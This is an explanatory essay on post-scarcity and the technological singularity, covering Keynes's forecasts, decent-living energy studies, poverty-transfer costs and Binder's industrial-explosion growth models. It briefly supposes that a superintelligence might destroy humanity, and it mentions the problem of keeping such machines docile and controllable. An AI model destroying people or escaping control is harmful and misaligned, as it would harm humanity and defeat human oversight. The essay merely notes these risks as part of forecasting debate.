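# Post-Scarcity and the Technological Singularity: Which Comes First, and Whether Abundance Needs Superintelligence

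## What do "post-scarcity" and "the singularity" mean?

Post-scarcity is a hypothetical economy in which machines produce most goods so plentifully, and with so little human labour, that everyone can have them cheaply or free. The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which technical progress, usually in artificial intelligence, becomes so fast that it transforms human life. Forecasters often expect the two together. Which would come first depends on how the terms are defined, and writers have used each in several ways. For example, some use "post-scarcity" for a world without hunger and others for a world in which anybody can have a mansion, and the first could exist long before the second.

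Both ideas are older than modern AI. In the 1850s notebooks now known as the *Grundrisse*, Karl Marx expected machinery to reduce the labour society needs and free people's time for art and science. The word "singularity" entered the discussion in 1958, when the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about progress so rapid that human affairs could not continue as before. Von Neumann seems to have had ordinary technical progress in mind, and the link with superhuman machines came later.

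### Three thresholds of post-scarcity

The lowest threshold is sufficiency, meaning that everyone has decent food, housing, health care, schooling and energy. Its best-known source is John Maynard Keynes's *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930). Keynes divided human needs into absolute needs, which people feel whatever their neighbours have, and relative needs, which people feel only because satisfying those needs lifts them above their neighbours. Relative needs may be insatiable, but absolute needs can be satisfied, and Keynes thought humanity might do this within a hundred years, barring major wars and a large rise in population. That would solve what he called the economic problem, the struggle for subsistence.

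Keynes based his forecast on compound growth. Capital that grows by 2 per cent a year multiplies seven and a half times in a century, and technical efficiency was also rising by more than 1 per cent a year. He therefore expected the standard of life in "progressive countries" to be between four and eight times as high by 2030. His argument does not require a machine that thinks. He expected the change to come gradually, as larger and larger groups of people stopped having to worry about necessities. But his forecast covered only the progressive countries, so sufficiency for everyone on Earth would go beyond what he predicted.

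The middle threshold is affluence for all, where everyone could live as a wealthy American does today. Aaron Bastani's manifesto *Fully Automated Luxury Communism* (2019) comes close to this, since he wants everyone to have luxuries that only the rich have had so far. Bastani relies on five technologies: automation of labour, nearly free solar power, asteroid mining, gene editing, and food grown without animals. Reviewers objected that he says little about how society would get there. Wealthy Americans also buy other people's time by hiring cleaners, drivers, tutors and nurses. Everyone can't have such services at once unless machines do much of the work, which is one reason discussion of this threshold leads so quickly to AI.

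Full abundance, the highest threshold, means people can have whatever they want without giving up something else. It is mostly found in fiction. The people of *Star Trek* own replicators, machines that make any object on request, and the economist Manu Saadia wrote *Trekonomics* (2016) about how such a society would work. Few serious writers on post-scarcity expect anything so complete. Keynes's relative needs are one obstacle, since some things, such as rank or the best address, are positional goods. Their value depends on others having less of them, and no factory can make more of them.

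### Sharing existing output or producing far more

Writers on post-scarcity also disagree about what prevents it. In his essay collection *Post-Scarcity Anarchism* (1971), Murray Bookchin argued that advanced industrial societies already had the means to achieve it, but that the state, social hierarchy and production for profit stood in the way. Saadia similarly concluded that post-scarcity is less a matter of wealth than of how a society organises itself. In this political sense, post-scarcity means that a society meets everyone's needs by sharing what it already produces.

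The technological idea is that output becomes so large that how it is shared hardly matters. Adrian Bowyer, who created the RepRap, a 3D printer meant to print its own parts, reasoned that anyone who owned a self-copying machine could sell copies, and that competition would push the price down to little more than the cost of materials and energy. The same would hold for whatever the machine could make. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, Robin Hanson expects a similar result from an economy run by machine workers. Wages might collapse, but a small part of the new wealth would be enough for humans to live on comfortably. Sharing would still matter to people who own nothing and can earn nothing, because they would need a share, however small.

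The two ideas imply different timelines. If post-scarcity is a political choice, it doesn't depend on the singularity or on any particular machine existing first. But sharing current output could reach only the lowest threshold. Everyone can live as today's wealthy do only once average output has risen to that level, so the argument about AI mostly concerns the middle threshold.

### Three senses of "singularity"

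*An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) lists nine meanings of "singularity", including accelerating change, the appearance of superintelligence, and the point when progress stops speeding up and begins to slow. The range of meanings has caused confusion, and AISafety.info, a site that explains AI risk to newcomers, notes that AI alignment researchers now seldom use the word. Three of the meanings matter for whether post-scarcity or the singularity comes first.

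The intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI improves AI, so that capability rises faster and faster. The idea goes back to the statistician I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better machine than humans can, the better machine could design a better one still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good added that the first such machine is the last invention humanity need make only if it is docile enough to tell its makers how to control it, a condition people often drop when they quote him.

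Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* separates three forms of the loop, which improve software, chip technology and the production of chips. AI will probably automate the software loop first and chip production last. The software loop also has the shortest delay (the time to train a new model), and chip production has the longest (the time to build a new factory). A loop doesn't have to lead to an explosion. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) uses "recursive self-improvement" for every case in which AI helps to build its successor, including those where progress gets only somewhat faster or the gains soon fizzle out.

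The second sense is a point beyond which prediction fails. Vinge (1993), a mathematician and novelist, described it in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* as a point at which "our old models must be discarded". He drew on the experience of science-fiction writers, who found that their most careful extrapolations led to a future they could not know. He thought greater-than-human intelligence would be the cause, and said he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030, which is coincidentally also the year Keynes's century ends.

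If the horizon is taken literally, nobody could forecast whether superintelligence would bring abundance, which makes the whole comparison difficult. Eliezer Yudkowsky stated this strong version in a 2007 post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It holds that knowing what a superhuman mind would do requires being equally intelligent, just as a person who could foresee all of a chess computer's moves would have to play as well as the computer. The weaker version leaves room for some reasoning, because a superintelligence might invent things nobody expected and still need energy, materials and time to build them.

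The growth singularity comes from economic models, where it means output that would become infinite at a finite date if nothing intervened. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two co-authors applied a similar idea to population. They fitted a curve to two thousand years of world population and found that it reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026 (Li, Gao and colleagues, *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, 2026). Population growth fell below the curve in the 1970s.

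Hardly anyone expects a literal infinity. Ord treats the infinite value as a sign that some force missing from the model must take over before that date. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) rules out infinite output as physically impossible but allows for a strong acceleration. In *Economic growth under transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek distinguish a "Type I" growth explosion, in which the growth rate rises without limit but output stays finite at every date, from a "Type II" explosion, in which output becomes infinite in finite time.

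Hanson uses the word more loosely still, for a sudden jump in the economy's growth rate. He measures growth by how long a quantity takes to double at its current rate. He estimates that the human population doubled about every 250,000 years when people lived by hunting and gathering, the farming population about every 900 years, and the industrial economy about every 15 years. Another jump of the same proportions would cut the doubling time to between a week and a month. Two earlier jumps (Hanson adds two more speculative ones from before human history) are weak evidence for such a number, as he partly concedes. But they do show that growth has sped up abruptly without any superhuman mind.

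How much there is to dispute about which comes first depends on which sense of "singularity" is meant. A growth singularity is by definition an enormous rise in output, so abundance in the technological sense could hardly come much later, and the two are nearly the same event. An intelligence explosion could in principle take place inside data centres while farms, houses and hospitals stay as they are, so the order is a real question in that case.

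### The gap between AGI and superintelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do people's work at a competitive cost. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best human experts in practically every field. Much of the disagreement about whether post-scarcity or the singularity comes first is about how long the period between AGI and superintelligence will last, and how much the economy could do during it.

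Some economists and forecasters think machines about as capable as people could greatly speed up economic growth. Hanson's forecast of very fast growth needs only machines that do most mental tasks as well as people do, because society could then manufacture workers instead of raising and educating them. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, calculates from data on American industry that total output could double about once a year once machines do all the work, even without another technical breakthrough. An industrial explosion is a feedback loop in which automated factories and robots build more factories and robots.

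Its speed limit is the Von Neumann growth rate, the fastest rate at which an economy can expand if it reinvests everything it produces. Binder's earlier *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates this rate from government tables of what each industry buys from the others, how much equipment it needs and how fast that equipment wears out. If households receive nothing, the whole surplus goes into new equipment, and all industries can grow at the same rate g, given by x − Ax = gBx. Here x is the outputs of all industries, Ax is what they use up in production (including wear on equipment), and Bx is the stock of equipment they need.

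In this equation, growth at a constant g is exponential, however fast it is, so an industrial explosion on these terms is not a growth singularity. An economy growing at exactly this rate also leaves nothing for people to consume, because all its output is reinvested. Post-scarcity begins only when somebody diverts part of that output to people, which slows growth.

The line between AGI and superintelligence is blurrier than their definitions suggest. Vinge called a human-level mind that runs much faster "weakly superhuman" and reserved "strong superhumanity" for minds of a different quality. A million fast copies of an AGI might outdo every laboratory in the world even if no single copy is more gifted than a good scientist, and forecasters may disagree about the order of events only because they classify such a collective differently. AI also advances unevenly. Li and colleagues report that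 in September 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated proof, with a version in the proof-checking language Lean, that the three-dimensional equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time under a smooth outside force. A system that beats the experts at mathematics but cannot run a warehouse is neither AGI nor superintelligence. As defined here, AGI must also be cheap enough to compete with workers, but superintelligence need not be, so a superintelligence that was very expensive to run could arrive before AGI.

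How far intelligence alone can raise output depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. When it is below one, the scarcer input limits output. A cook who runs short of butter can use margarine (high elasticity), but a cook with one small oven gains little from a tenth bag of flour (low elasticity). Nordhaus argued in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015) that whether computing can set off explosive growth depends on how well information substitutes for conventional inputs. His tests at the time suggested that no such singularity was near.

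The same logic applies between tasks. A weak link is a task that nobody can yet automate or speed up, so it limits the output of everything that depends on it. The economists Jones and Tonetti use the term for an economy where the elasticity of substitution among tasks is below one. If such links are common, even excellent AI adds only modestly to output until it can do nearly every task.

People could also choose to stop short of superintelligence and build tool AI, which they keep under their direction by limiting its autonomy, generality or intelligence. The research institute RAND contrasts a "Tool World", in which AI strictly assists people, with an "Agent World", in which autonomous AI can replace human workers completely. Reaching abundance through tools would avoid the risks of superintelligence, but people would still be a necessary input, and possibly the weakest one.

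### The possible orders

The answer may differ from one threshold to the next. The table sets out what is at issue at each.

| Threshold | With AGI but no superintelligence | With superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Within reach; better sharing might achieve it without AGI | Within reach if people stay safe and the output reaches the poor |
| Affluence for all | Disputed; depends on how fast robots and factories can multiply and on weak links | Plausible, though mines, power plants and houses still take time to build |
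| Full abundance | Out of reach, at least for positional goods | Still out of reach for positional goods |

For any one threshold, there are four possible orders:

- Abundance first. AGI, or automation narrower than that, raises output enough for everyone while the best AI is still roughly at the human level or below it. This requires either a long gap between AGI and superintelligence or very fast building within a short one.
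- Superintelligence first. AI research speeds itself up before robots, factories and power plants have multiplied, and the economy still looks ordinary when the first superintelligence appears.
- Both together. AGI sets off the intelligence explosion and the industrial explosion at about the same time, and each feeds the other. Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) belongs roughly here; according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited*, Kurzweil traced rising incomes to technical improvement and expected an AGI to be able to improve itself.
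- One without the other. Vinge thought that without superhuman minds there would be "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed", and compared the result to the golden age that the biologist Gunther Stent had predicted, which would also be an end of progress. Superintelligence without abundance is possible too, if it destroys humanity, which Vinge took seriously, or if whoever controls it keeps the output.

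## How much more would the world have to produce?

*Prosperity Within Limits?* (Chancel, Mohren and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the world economy produces about 17,000 euros' worth of goods and services per person each year, adjusted for price differences between countries. An equal split would give a family of four 68,000 euros, though about a quarter of that goes to investment and some of the rest to public services. By this measure the world already looks rich enough for sufficiency, but an average in euros doesn't show what is produced. A casino counts the same as a hospital that cost as much to build. Researchers who study sufficiency therefore mostly count energy, materials and hours of work.

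### What a decent life requires

Many of these studies start from "decent living standards", a list of goods and services that Narasimha Rao and Jihoon Min proposed in 2018 as the material basis of a decent life anywhere. *Providing decent living with minimum energy* (Millward-Hopkins, Steinberger and colleagues, 2020) turned the list into quantities. A household of four has 60 square metres of floor space, a cooker, a fridge-freezer and a laptop. Each person gets a little over 2,000 kilocalories and 50 litres of clean water a day, plus 4 kilograms of new clothes and 5,000 to 15,000 kilometres of travel a year. Everyone has access to a hospital, and all children go to school.

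For each item, they multiplied the quantity by the energy needed to supply one unit, including the energy used to make buildings, vehicles and appliances. The total came to 15.3 gigajoules per person a year, ranging from 13 to 18.4 across 119 countries, depending mainly on climate and how far people have to travel. This is final energy, the energy that reaches users after losses in power stations and refineries. For the whole population of 2050, it adds up to 149 exajoules a year (an exajoule is a billion gigajoules). That is over 60 per cent less than the world was using when they wrote, even though the population would be about 30 per cent larger.

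This low figure assumes that the best available technology is used everywhere and that very efficient new buildings replace the entire housing stock. When Millward-Hopkins and colleagues allowed smaller households, more meat and more flying, the figure rose to about 24 gigajoules. Less advanced technology alone raised it to 26, and the two changes together raised it to about 40, or just under 400 exajoules for the world. The world consumed 418 exajoules in 2019, so the present energy supply would barely cover even this version. The team acknowledges that such estimates also tend to be too low, because researchers are more likely to forget an essential good than to count it twice.

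Hickel and Sullivan (2024), in *How much growth is required to achieve good lives for all?*, used a later version of the energy estimate and added materials. They found that decent living for 8.5 billion people would take 30 per cent of current energy use with the most efficient technology, and 44 per cent with good technology already in wide use. It would take 29 to 42 per cent of current material use. Allowing as much inequality as surveys suggest people find fair adds another 40 per cent to the requirement. They also argue that the world could triple the standard for everyone within its existing capacity. But this holds only for the most efficient technology, because tripling the energy figure for widely used technology gives about 549 exajoules, or 132 per cent of current use.

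The usual estimate of the growth needed to end poverty is much larger. It assumes that every poorer country must reach the average income of a rich country with little poverty, often Denmark, which would require world output to rise at least fourfold. Hickel and Sullivan object that rich countries also produce many things that do little for anyone's basic needs, such as private jets, fast fashion and advertising. Their own standard is still far above what most people have, and they estimate that over 80 per cent of the world's population lacks at least one item on the list.

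Critics of Rao and Min's list think it is too short. *Degrowth is more than just consuming less* (McElroy, 2025) describes a study by McElroy and Dan O'Neill that worked out what two standards of living would require if Britain's present supply chains provided them. The lower standard follows Rao and Min's list. It includes no beds, furniture or eating utensils, and no money for universities, public safety or the upkeep of buildings and roads. It would also cut British health spending by more than 80 per cent. The higher standard is based on what British residents told researchers was the minimum for a socially acceptable life.

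| Standard of living | Hours per worker per week | Energy, against world average | Materials, against world average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decent living list | 18 | 38% less | 52% less |
| British minimum | 46 | 28% more | 15% more |
| Current British consumption | 65 | not given | not given |

The last row shows 65 hours because Britain imports more than half of the labour that goes into what it consumes. Working-age people in Britain average less than 20 hours of paid work a week.

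Giving everyone the British minimum would therefore take somewhat more than the world now produces, at least with present methods. McElroy changed only what people consume, not how it is produced, whereas the lower estimates assume better buildings, vehicles and appliances. Much of the disagreement is about what counts as enough. Under either estimate, providing enough for everyone would require far less than a fourfold rise in output.

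### The price of ending extreme poverty

A much lower target is to lift everyone above the extreme poverty line, an income of two or three dollars a day. *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* (Sahoo, Blumenstock and colleagues, 2025) uses household surveys from 23 countries, home to half of the world's poor, to estimate that cash transfers of $170 billion a year would cut the poverty rate in those countries from 12 per cent to 1 per cent. Doing the same worldwide would cost about 0.3 per cent of global GDP, which Stanford's business school puts at roughly $318 billion a year.

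Earlier calculations often used the poverty gap, the total amount by which poor people's incomes fall short of the poverty line. This would be the cost of ending poverty if a government knew everyone's income and could pay each poor person exactly what they lacked. In practice, governments have to guess who is poor from things they can observe, so some money goes to people who don't need it and some poor people get more than they lack. Sahoo and colleagues account for this, which is why their estimate is 5.5 times the corresponding reduction in the poverty gap, but it is still only 19 per cent of what a universal basic income would cost.

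Ending extreme poverty through growth alone would take far longer than ending it through transfers. Fabre (2024), in *Shortfall of Domestic Resources to Eradicate Extreme Poverty by 2030*, calculates that even with very optimistic growth of 7 per cent every year from 2022 to 2030, 3 per cent of humanity would remain in extreme poverty if inequality did not fall. Fabre also cites David Woodward's 2015 estimate that growth alone would need more than a century and a world GDP of over $100,000 per person. Most of the money for transfers in low-income countries would have to come from abroad, because a basic income at the national poverty line would cost 79 per cent of their GDP on average.

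### Could people agree to share it?

All these totals are calculated as if redistributing the world's output would not change its size. But some people might work and invest less if the proceeds went elsewhere. Millward-Hopkins and colleagues say their work "entirely avoided the most difficult question" of how to get from today's inequality to a decent life for everyone, and they ask what sort of culture would accept the necessary policies.

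The development economist Lant Pritchett observes in *The case for sustained, rapid, inclusive-enough economic growth* that many countries have achieved long periods of rapid growth that reduced poverty, without managing to reduce inequality or run effective public programmes on a large scale. If governments have found growth easier than redistribution, a plan that needs less growth and more redistribution may be harder to carry out than one that relies more on growth, even if it needs little energy.

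Hickel and Sullivan reply that public provision has worked in poor countries. Their main example is China in the 1980s, when the state still kept food and housing cheap. They count people as extremely poor if they cannot afford a basket of basic necessities. By that measure, extreme poverty averaged 5.6 per cent in China between 1981 and 1990, against 51 per cent in India. China's rate then rose to a peak of 68 per cent during the market reforms of the 1990s, even though GDP per person was growing. The World Bank's measure, which uses a fixed income line, shows the opposite trend, with extreme poverty in China falling from 88 per cent in 1981 to zero by 2018.

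If the basket measure is right, a poor country can meet basic needs at a low level of output. But the country in this case was a one-party state providing for its own population, which is weak evidence that voters in rich countries would consume less to help people abroad. Pritchett's objection is much stronger against the full decent-living programme, which would require governments to decide which industries shrink, than against cash transfers, which cost 0.3 per cent of world GDP and need no change in what factories make. The world has the energy and materials for sufficiency, but that alone is no reason to expect it to happen.

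### Keynes's forecast after ninety years

Britain's experience suggests that producing several times as much does not by itself give everyone enough. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, Keynes forecast that living standards would rise four- to eightfold by 2030. This was a bold forecast, since he observed that in the four thousand years before 1700 the best periods had been at most twice as good as the worst. Crafts (2021), in *The 15-Hour Week*, finds that British GDP per person in 2011 was a little over five times its 1931 level. The forecast had therefore come true nearly twenty years early, even though Britain grew more slowly than most other advanced economies. Yet Hickel and Sullivan cite a figure of 4.7 million people in Britain without secure access to nutritious food.

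Keynes's other forecast, a 15-hour working week, has been less accurate. British men worked about 48 hours a week in 1931 and about 35 in 2011, averaged over the year. Most of that fall had happened by 1980.

Economists have several explanations for why people work more than Keynes forecast. A higher wage lets people afford more time off, but it also makes each hour off more expensive in lost pay, and Keynes seems to have underrated the second effect. New products also created new wants, which advertising may have strengthened, and people kept spending to match or outdo their neighbours. Keynes had identified this last motive in his own essay, where he called it relative needs.

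Crafts adds that a 20-year-old man in 2011 could expect 58 per cent more hours of leisure and housework over his lifetime than one in 1931, probably more than Keynes would have predicted. About 69 per cent of the increase falls in retirement. People now live much longer after they stop working, and having to save for those years keeps their working hours up.

McElroy's 18 hours a week for the decent living list happens to be close to Keynes's 15. People might have been able to work a short week if they had accepted a very plain standard of living, but they chose more goods, and they may do so again if AI makes goods cheaper. What people regard as enough would then rise with output.

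### Ten times today's output

The next threshold, affluence for all, is much further away. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standards of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, not counting luxuries that cheap production would make affordable, such as custom-built mansions. The essay gives no itemised calculation. As a rough check, ten times the present world average would be 170,000 euros per person, or 680,000 for a family of four, which is wealthy by American standards even after subtracting investment and public services. Chancel and colleagues put the average standard of the richest countries at about 60,000 euros per person, only three and a half times the world average.

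If output grows by a fraction g each year, it takes ln 10 / ln(1 + g) years to rise tenfold. The table also gives the times for the fourfold rise in the Danish calculation and for a twelvefold rise, which would be needed to meet a tenfold target if the population grows by a fifth.

| Growth per year | Fourfold | Tenfold | Twelvefold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 70 years | 116 years | 125 years |
| 3% | 47 years | 78 years | 84 years |
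| 10% | 15 years | 24 years | 26 years |
| 30% | 5.3 years | 8.8 years | 9.5 years |
| 100% (doubling yearly) | 2 years | 3.3 years | 3.6 years |

Population growth adds little to the wait, because economic growth compounds. If the economy grows by 2 per cent a year, population growth adds nine years to a wait of more than a century, and if output doubles every year, it adds about three months. The rate of economic growth matters far more. Rich economies have typically grown by about 2 per cent a year and the world by about 3, so the first two rows assume no great change. The last row is roughly the pace that Binder expects of a fully automated economy (the next section examines how output could double that fast). Binder allows more time than the table, "within a decade or so of full automation", since the robots and factories would first have to be built and people would consume part of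 the output in the meantime.

The table's figures also hold only if physical output grows as fast as GDP, which it may not. Education, health, leisure and other services make up 52 per cent of world GDP, but Chancel and colleagues find that they account for only 18 per cent of the energy that industries use. A country can therefore raise its GDP for years through more schooling and surgery while its steel output hardly changes. If rich countries continue to grow this way, physical output would take more than 116 years to grow tenfold at 2 per cent GDP growth.

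Binder measures physical output because prices would become a poor guide once machines made nearly everything. A tenfold rise in steel, housing and vehicles would still not include the personal services that wealthy households buy.

The average living standard of today's rich countries lies between sufficiency and Binder's target, and the rest of the world could reach it through ordinary growth by the end of the century. In the main scenario of Chancel and colleagues, every country reaches 60,000 euros per person by 2100. The poorest regions grow by 3 to 4 per cent a year, as East Asia did on average over the past 75 years, and the richest by no more than half a per cent. Growth per person for the world as a whole is only about 1.7 per cent a year.

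The difficulty in that scenario is the climate. Warming stays just below 2°C, but only if energy systems decarbonise quickly, working hours halve, and North Americans eat less than a quarter as much red meat. The investment and other costs come to 10 to 12 per cent of world GDP every year from 2030 to 2060. Two alternative scenarios with higher world GDP and none of these changes lead to more than 4°C of warming.

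O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) argue in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* that advanced AI would be more dangerous in an economy that seeks endless growth than in one that seeks enough for everybody within environmental limits. They also compare forecasts of AI's effect on GDP, which range from a few per cent over a decade to explosive growth. They think the forecasts differ mainly because AI researchers expect AGI and most economists do not.

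The thresholds therefore depend on AI to very different degrees. Ending extreme poverty and providing the most basic version of sufficiency need no new technology and no increase in total world output, though poor countries would have to produce more of the right things. A fuller version, like the British minimum, needs modest growth or more efficient production. The average standard of today's rich countries needs several decades of growth at familiar rates and a rapid change of energy system. Only affluence for all needs growth far faster than any in history, unless people are willing to wait about a century. No increase in output would be enough for full abundance, because positional goods would remain scarce.

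Whether affluence comes before superintelligence depends heavily on when superintelligence arrives. For affluence to come first, output would have to grow by a little over 3 per cent a year, starting now, if superintelligence arrived in 2100, and by about 30 per cent a year if it arrived in 2035.

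## Could human-level AI and robots produce abundance on their own?

The most detailed case for abundance without superintelligence is a series of calculations published in 2026 by Damon Binder of the grant-maker Coefficient Giving. Binder assumes that technology stops advancing once AGI arrives. AI does not improve itself, and factories keep using American methods from 2017, except that machines do the work of people. Binder finds that output could still double about once a year. If so, affluence for all would be years away instead of a century.

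### Why the workforce limits growth today

A country that doubled its factories overnight would not double its output, because it would have no one to staff the new ones. As long as the number of workers stays the same, each extra machine adds less than the one before, an effect economists call diminishing returns to capital. So there is little point in adding machines much faster. Binder notes that people consume about four-fifths of what the economy produces, and that most of the rest only replaces worn-out equipment. In standard growth theory, a country that already has the best technology can keep raising its output per worker only through new ideas.

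Factories can make robots and computer chips, but not people. Once robots and chips do the work, a company that builds a new plant can also build its workforce, and the hundredth plant is as productive as the first. Growth then requires no new ideas. Trammell and Korinek similarly find that fully automating production would dramatically raise the growth rate by itself, whereas automating research might not. This helps the case for abundance coming first, because an intelligence explosion begins with automated research, which this kind of growth doesn't require.

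The argument needs robots, and Binder thinks AGI would soon supply them. An AI that can do every remote job must be good at spatial reasoning and at predicting how objects behave, because engineers and animators need both. The hardware has existed for decades. Operators have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and surgeons now operate through similar machines, so a machine under competent control can do skilled physical work. But companies paid for remote control only where a person could not be present, so these examples are weaker evidence that machines could do such work cheaply in every trade.

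### An economy with two industries

Binder takes the growth rate from the US government's input-output tables, which record trade between industries. The entry for aluminium smelting, for example, covers electricity, ore and machining. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s, and the government now surveys businesses for its tables every five years.

A made-up economy with only two industries, a steel mill and a machine shop, shows how the calculation works. It has 100 identical machines and no workers. Each machine in the mill makes 10 tonnes of steel a year, and each machine in the shop uses 10 tonnes of steel a year to build one new machine. One machine in ten wears out each year.

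If 50 machines work in each place, the mill makes 500 tonnes, exactly enough for the shop to build 50 machines. Ten of those replace worn-out machines and the other 40 add to the stock of 100, so the stock grows by 40 per cent a year. If new machines start work at once, divided equally between mill and shop, the economy doubles every ln 2 / 0.4 = 1.7 years. In the equation x − Ax = gBx, the line for steel is 500 − 500 = 0, because the shop uses all the steel, and the line for machines is 50 − 10 = g × 100. So g, this economy's Von Neumann growth rate, is 0.4.

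Small changes to the example show what affects the rate:

- With 80 machines in the mill and 20 in the shop, the shop builds only 20 new ones. Growth falls to 10 per cent, and most of the steel lies unused.
- If every machine runs for twice as many hours and still wears out at the same yearly rate, the shop builds 100 new machines and growth rises to 90 per cent.
- If the shop spends part of its time on cars for households and builds only 30 machines, growth falls to 20 per cent.
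- If each machine needs a human operator and there are only 100 operators, growth stops.

*The AI Industrial Explosion* does the same for 398 industries in the United States, using a computer to find the proportions in which they grow fastest. The method has had some success. In 1945 Leontief used his tables to project how much steel the country would need in 1950, and he was right to within a couple of percentage points. But that forecast covered only five years, in an economy that changed far less than a fully automated one would.

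### Growth rates with today's methods

The table gives Binder's annual growth rates. Each row adds a further cost to those above it. The rates are continuous, so 0.61 means output multiplies by e^0.61, or 1.84, in a year. "Full capacity" means no machine stands idle during existing shifts, and "wartime shifts" means plants run day and night with ordinary stops for maintenance. The last column allows no stops. Binder expects an automated economy to fall between the last two columns.

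| Costs included | Today's use of plants | Full capacity | Wartime shifts | Every hour of the week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (free labour) | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| Robots and computing | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| Dearer mining and fuel | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| Construction and delivery delays | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| Consumption by households | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.57 |
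| Doubling time with all costs | 3.0 years | 2.3 years | 2.2 years | 1.2 years |

Replacing workers would cost little by Binder's estimates. Binder assumes a robot body costs $30,000, about the price of a car, which uses similar parts. Working around the clock at $30 an hour, the robot would do about $260,000 worth of work a year and pay for itself in six weeks. The AI that controls it runs in a data centre. To estimate the cost of that AI, Binder uses the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 estimate of how much computing power matches a human brain. On that basis, a server would cost $425,000, including its share of the building and power supply, and replace about 130 workers, which is about $3,300 per worker.

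If robots and computing both cost ten times as much, the annual growth rate with wartime shifts falls from 0.79 to 0.46, and output still doubles in a year and a half. But Carlsmith's plausible range spans four orders of magnitude, so if his central figure is in the middle, the upper end is a hundred times that figure, well beyond Binder's pessimistic case.

Minerals are a smaller obstacle than one might expect, because a fast-growing economy is built mostly from steel, and iron ore is plentiful. Miners dig the richest ore first, so the average grade of copper ore has fallen from about 2 per cent in 1900 to 0.5 per cent today, and a larger economy would have to process more rock for each tonne of metal. Binder estimates the loss from poorer ores at about 0.02 a year over the first several doublings. Copper becomes harder to get as the economy nears ten times its present size, although aluminium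 can replace it in most electrical uses.

Oil is a more serious limit. About 1,500 billion barrels remain, and building a second capital stock as large as today's would use 700 to 1,000 billion. An economy ten times today's size couldn't run on oil, and burning enough coal instead would be catastrophic for the climate. Assuming wartime shifts and ignoring delays and consumption, Binder finds a rate of 0.50 for an economy powered entirely by nuclear plants at 2030 costs and 0.45 for one powered by solar panels with four hours of battery storage. Binder accepts that four hours is not enough for a reliable supply, so the true figure for solar power alone would be lower.

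The table seems to overstate growth without fossil fuels. Its third row accounts for the switch away from them only by doubling the cost of mining, which leaves the rate at 0.70, about what Binder finds for solar power with no storage. If delays and consumption reduce the nuclear and solar rates by the same proportion as they reduce 0.70, output doubles in a little over three years and rises tenfold in ten or eleven. This calculation is rough, but affluence for all would require an electric economy, so it is probably a better guide to that threshold than the headline figure of one doubling a year.

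Delays matter because materials in an unfinished factory produce nothing. In an economy that doubles every ten months, a two-year wait loses more than a doubling. If structures came into use two years after their materials arrived, the growth rate at wartime shifts would fall from 0.79 to 0.49, even with no delay for equipment. The table uses delays of six months for structures and one month for equipment. Since materials arrive gradually during construction, an average wait of six months means a factory takes about a year to build. This assumption is not very bold, because most factories now take one to two years and Tesla built its Shanghai plant in 168 days.

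The largest deduction is for consumption, and this one is a choice. Binder uses a standard economic model of how people weigh goods now against more goods later, with settings that lead them to reinvest a little over half of output. If that share stays constant, the supply of goods to households grows as fast as the rest of the economy. A society that wanted abundance sooner could consume more at first but would have less to consume a decade later.

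The results are similar for other rich countries. Using coarser tables for 18 countries, including the United States, Binder finds an average free-labour rate of 0.54, with Germany at 0.39. The study omits the British and Irish figures because of data problems, and it has no reliable figures for China, the world's largest machinery producer.

These rates could also be too low, because companies designed today's methods around expensive human workers. An automated plant needs no offices or canteen. It could also use cheaper machines that wear out sooner, because the economy would grow so fast that a machine's output in later decades would be a tiny share of the total. Binder also considers reviving old methods. American factories in 1947 used more workers and less equipment for the same output, which would be an advantage if labour were nearly free, and the growth rate possible with free labour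 has more than halved since then. With these changes, Binder estimates that output could double every four to eight months without new technology. The saving on offices is fairly certain. The effect of shorter-lived machines is much harder to judge, and some goods made in 1947 are not really comparable with modern ones.

### How long the first doubling would take

All these rates apply to an economy that already has the right proportions. The actual economy has many shops and houses and few machine tools, like the example with too many machines in the steel mill. Binder first estimates the delay with a simple model. Investors put a fraction i of the existing economy's yearly output Y into a separate automated sector, which reinvests everything it makes and would grow at the rate g by itself. Its capital K then grows as

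dK/dt = gK + iY.

Starting from nothing, the sector has K = (iY/g)(e^(gt) − 1) after t years. If it needs k dollars of capital to produce a dollar's worth of output a year, it matches the old economy when K = kY. Total output has then doubled, and solving for the time gives

T = (1/g) ln(1 + gk/i).

In the United States, k is about 3. About 13 per cent of GDP goes into structures, equipment and housing, which is roughly the most that investors could divert. Binder estimates that the first doubling would take about five years if they diverted that whole share, and about twelve if they diverted only 0.1 per cent. The table shows the formula's results for k = 3 at a growth rate close to Binder's and at half that rate.

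| Share of output invested | g = 0.6 | g = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 13% | 4.5 years | 6.9 years |
| 1% | 8.7 years | 15.0 years |
| 0.1% | 12.5 years | 22.7 years |

Investing a share 130 times smaller delays the doubling by only eight years at the higher growth rate, because most of the sector's capital comes from its own growth. A few determined companies could therefore start an industrial explosion even if the rest of the economy didn't take part.

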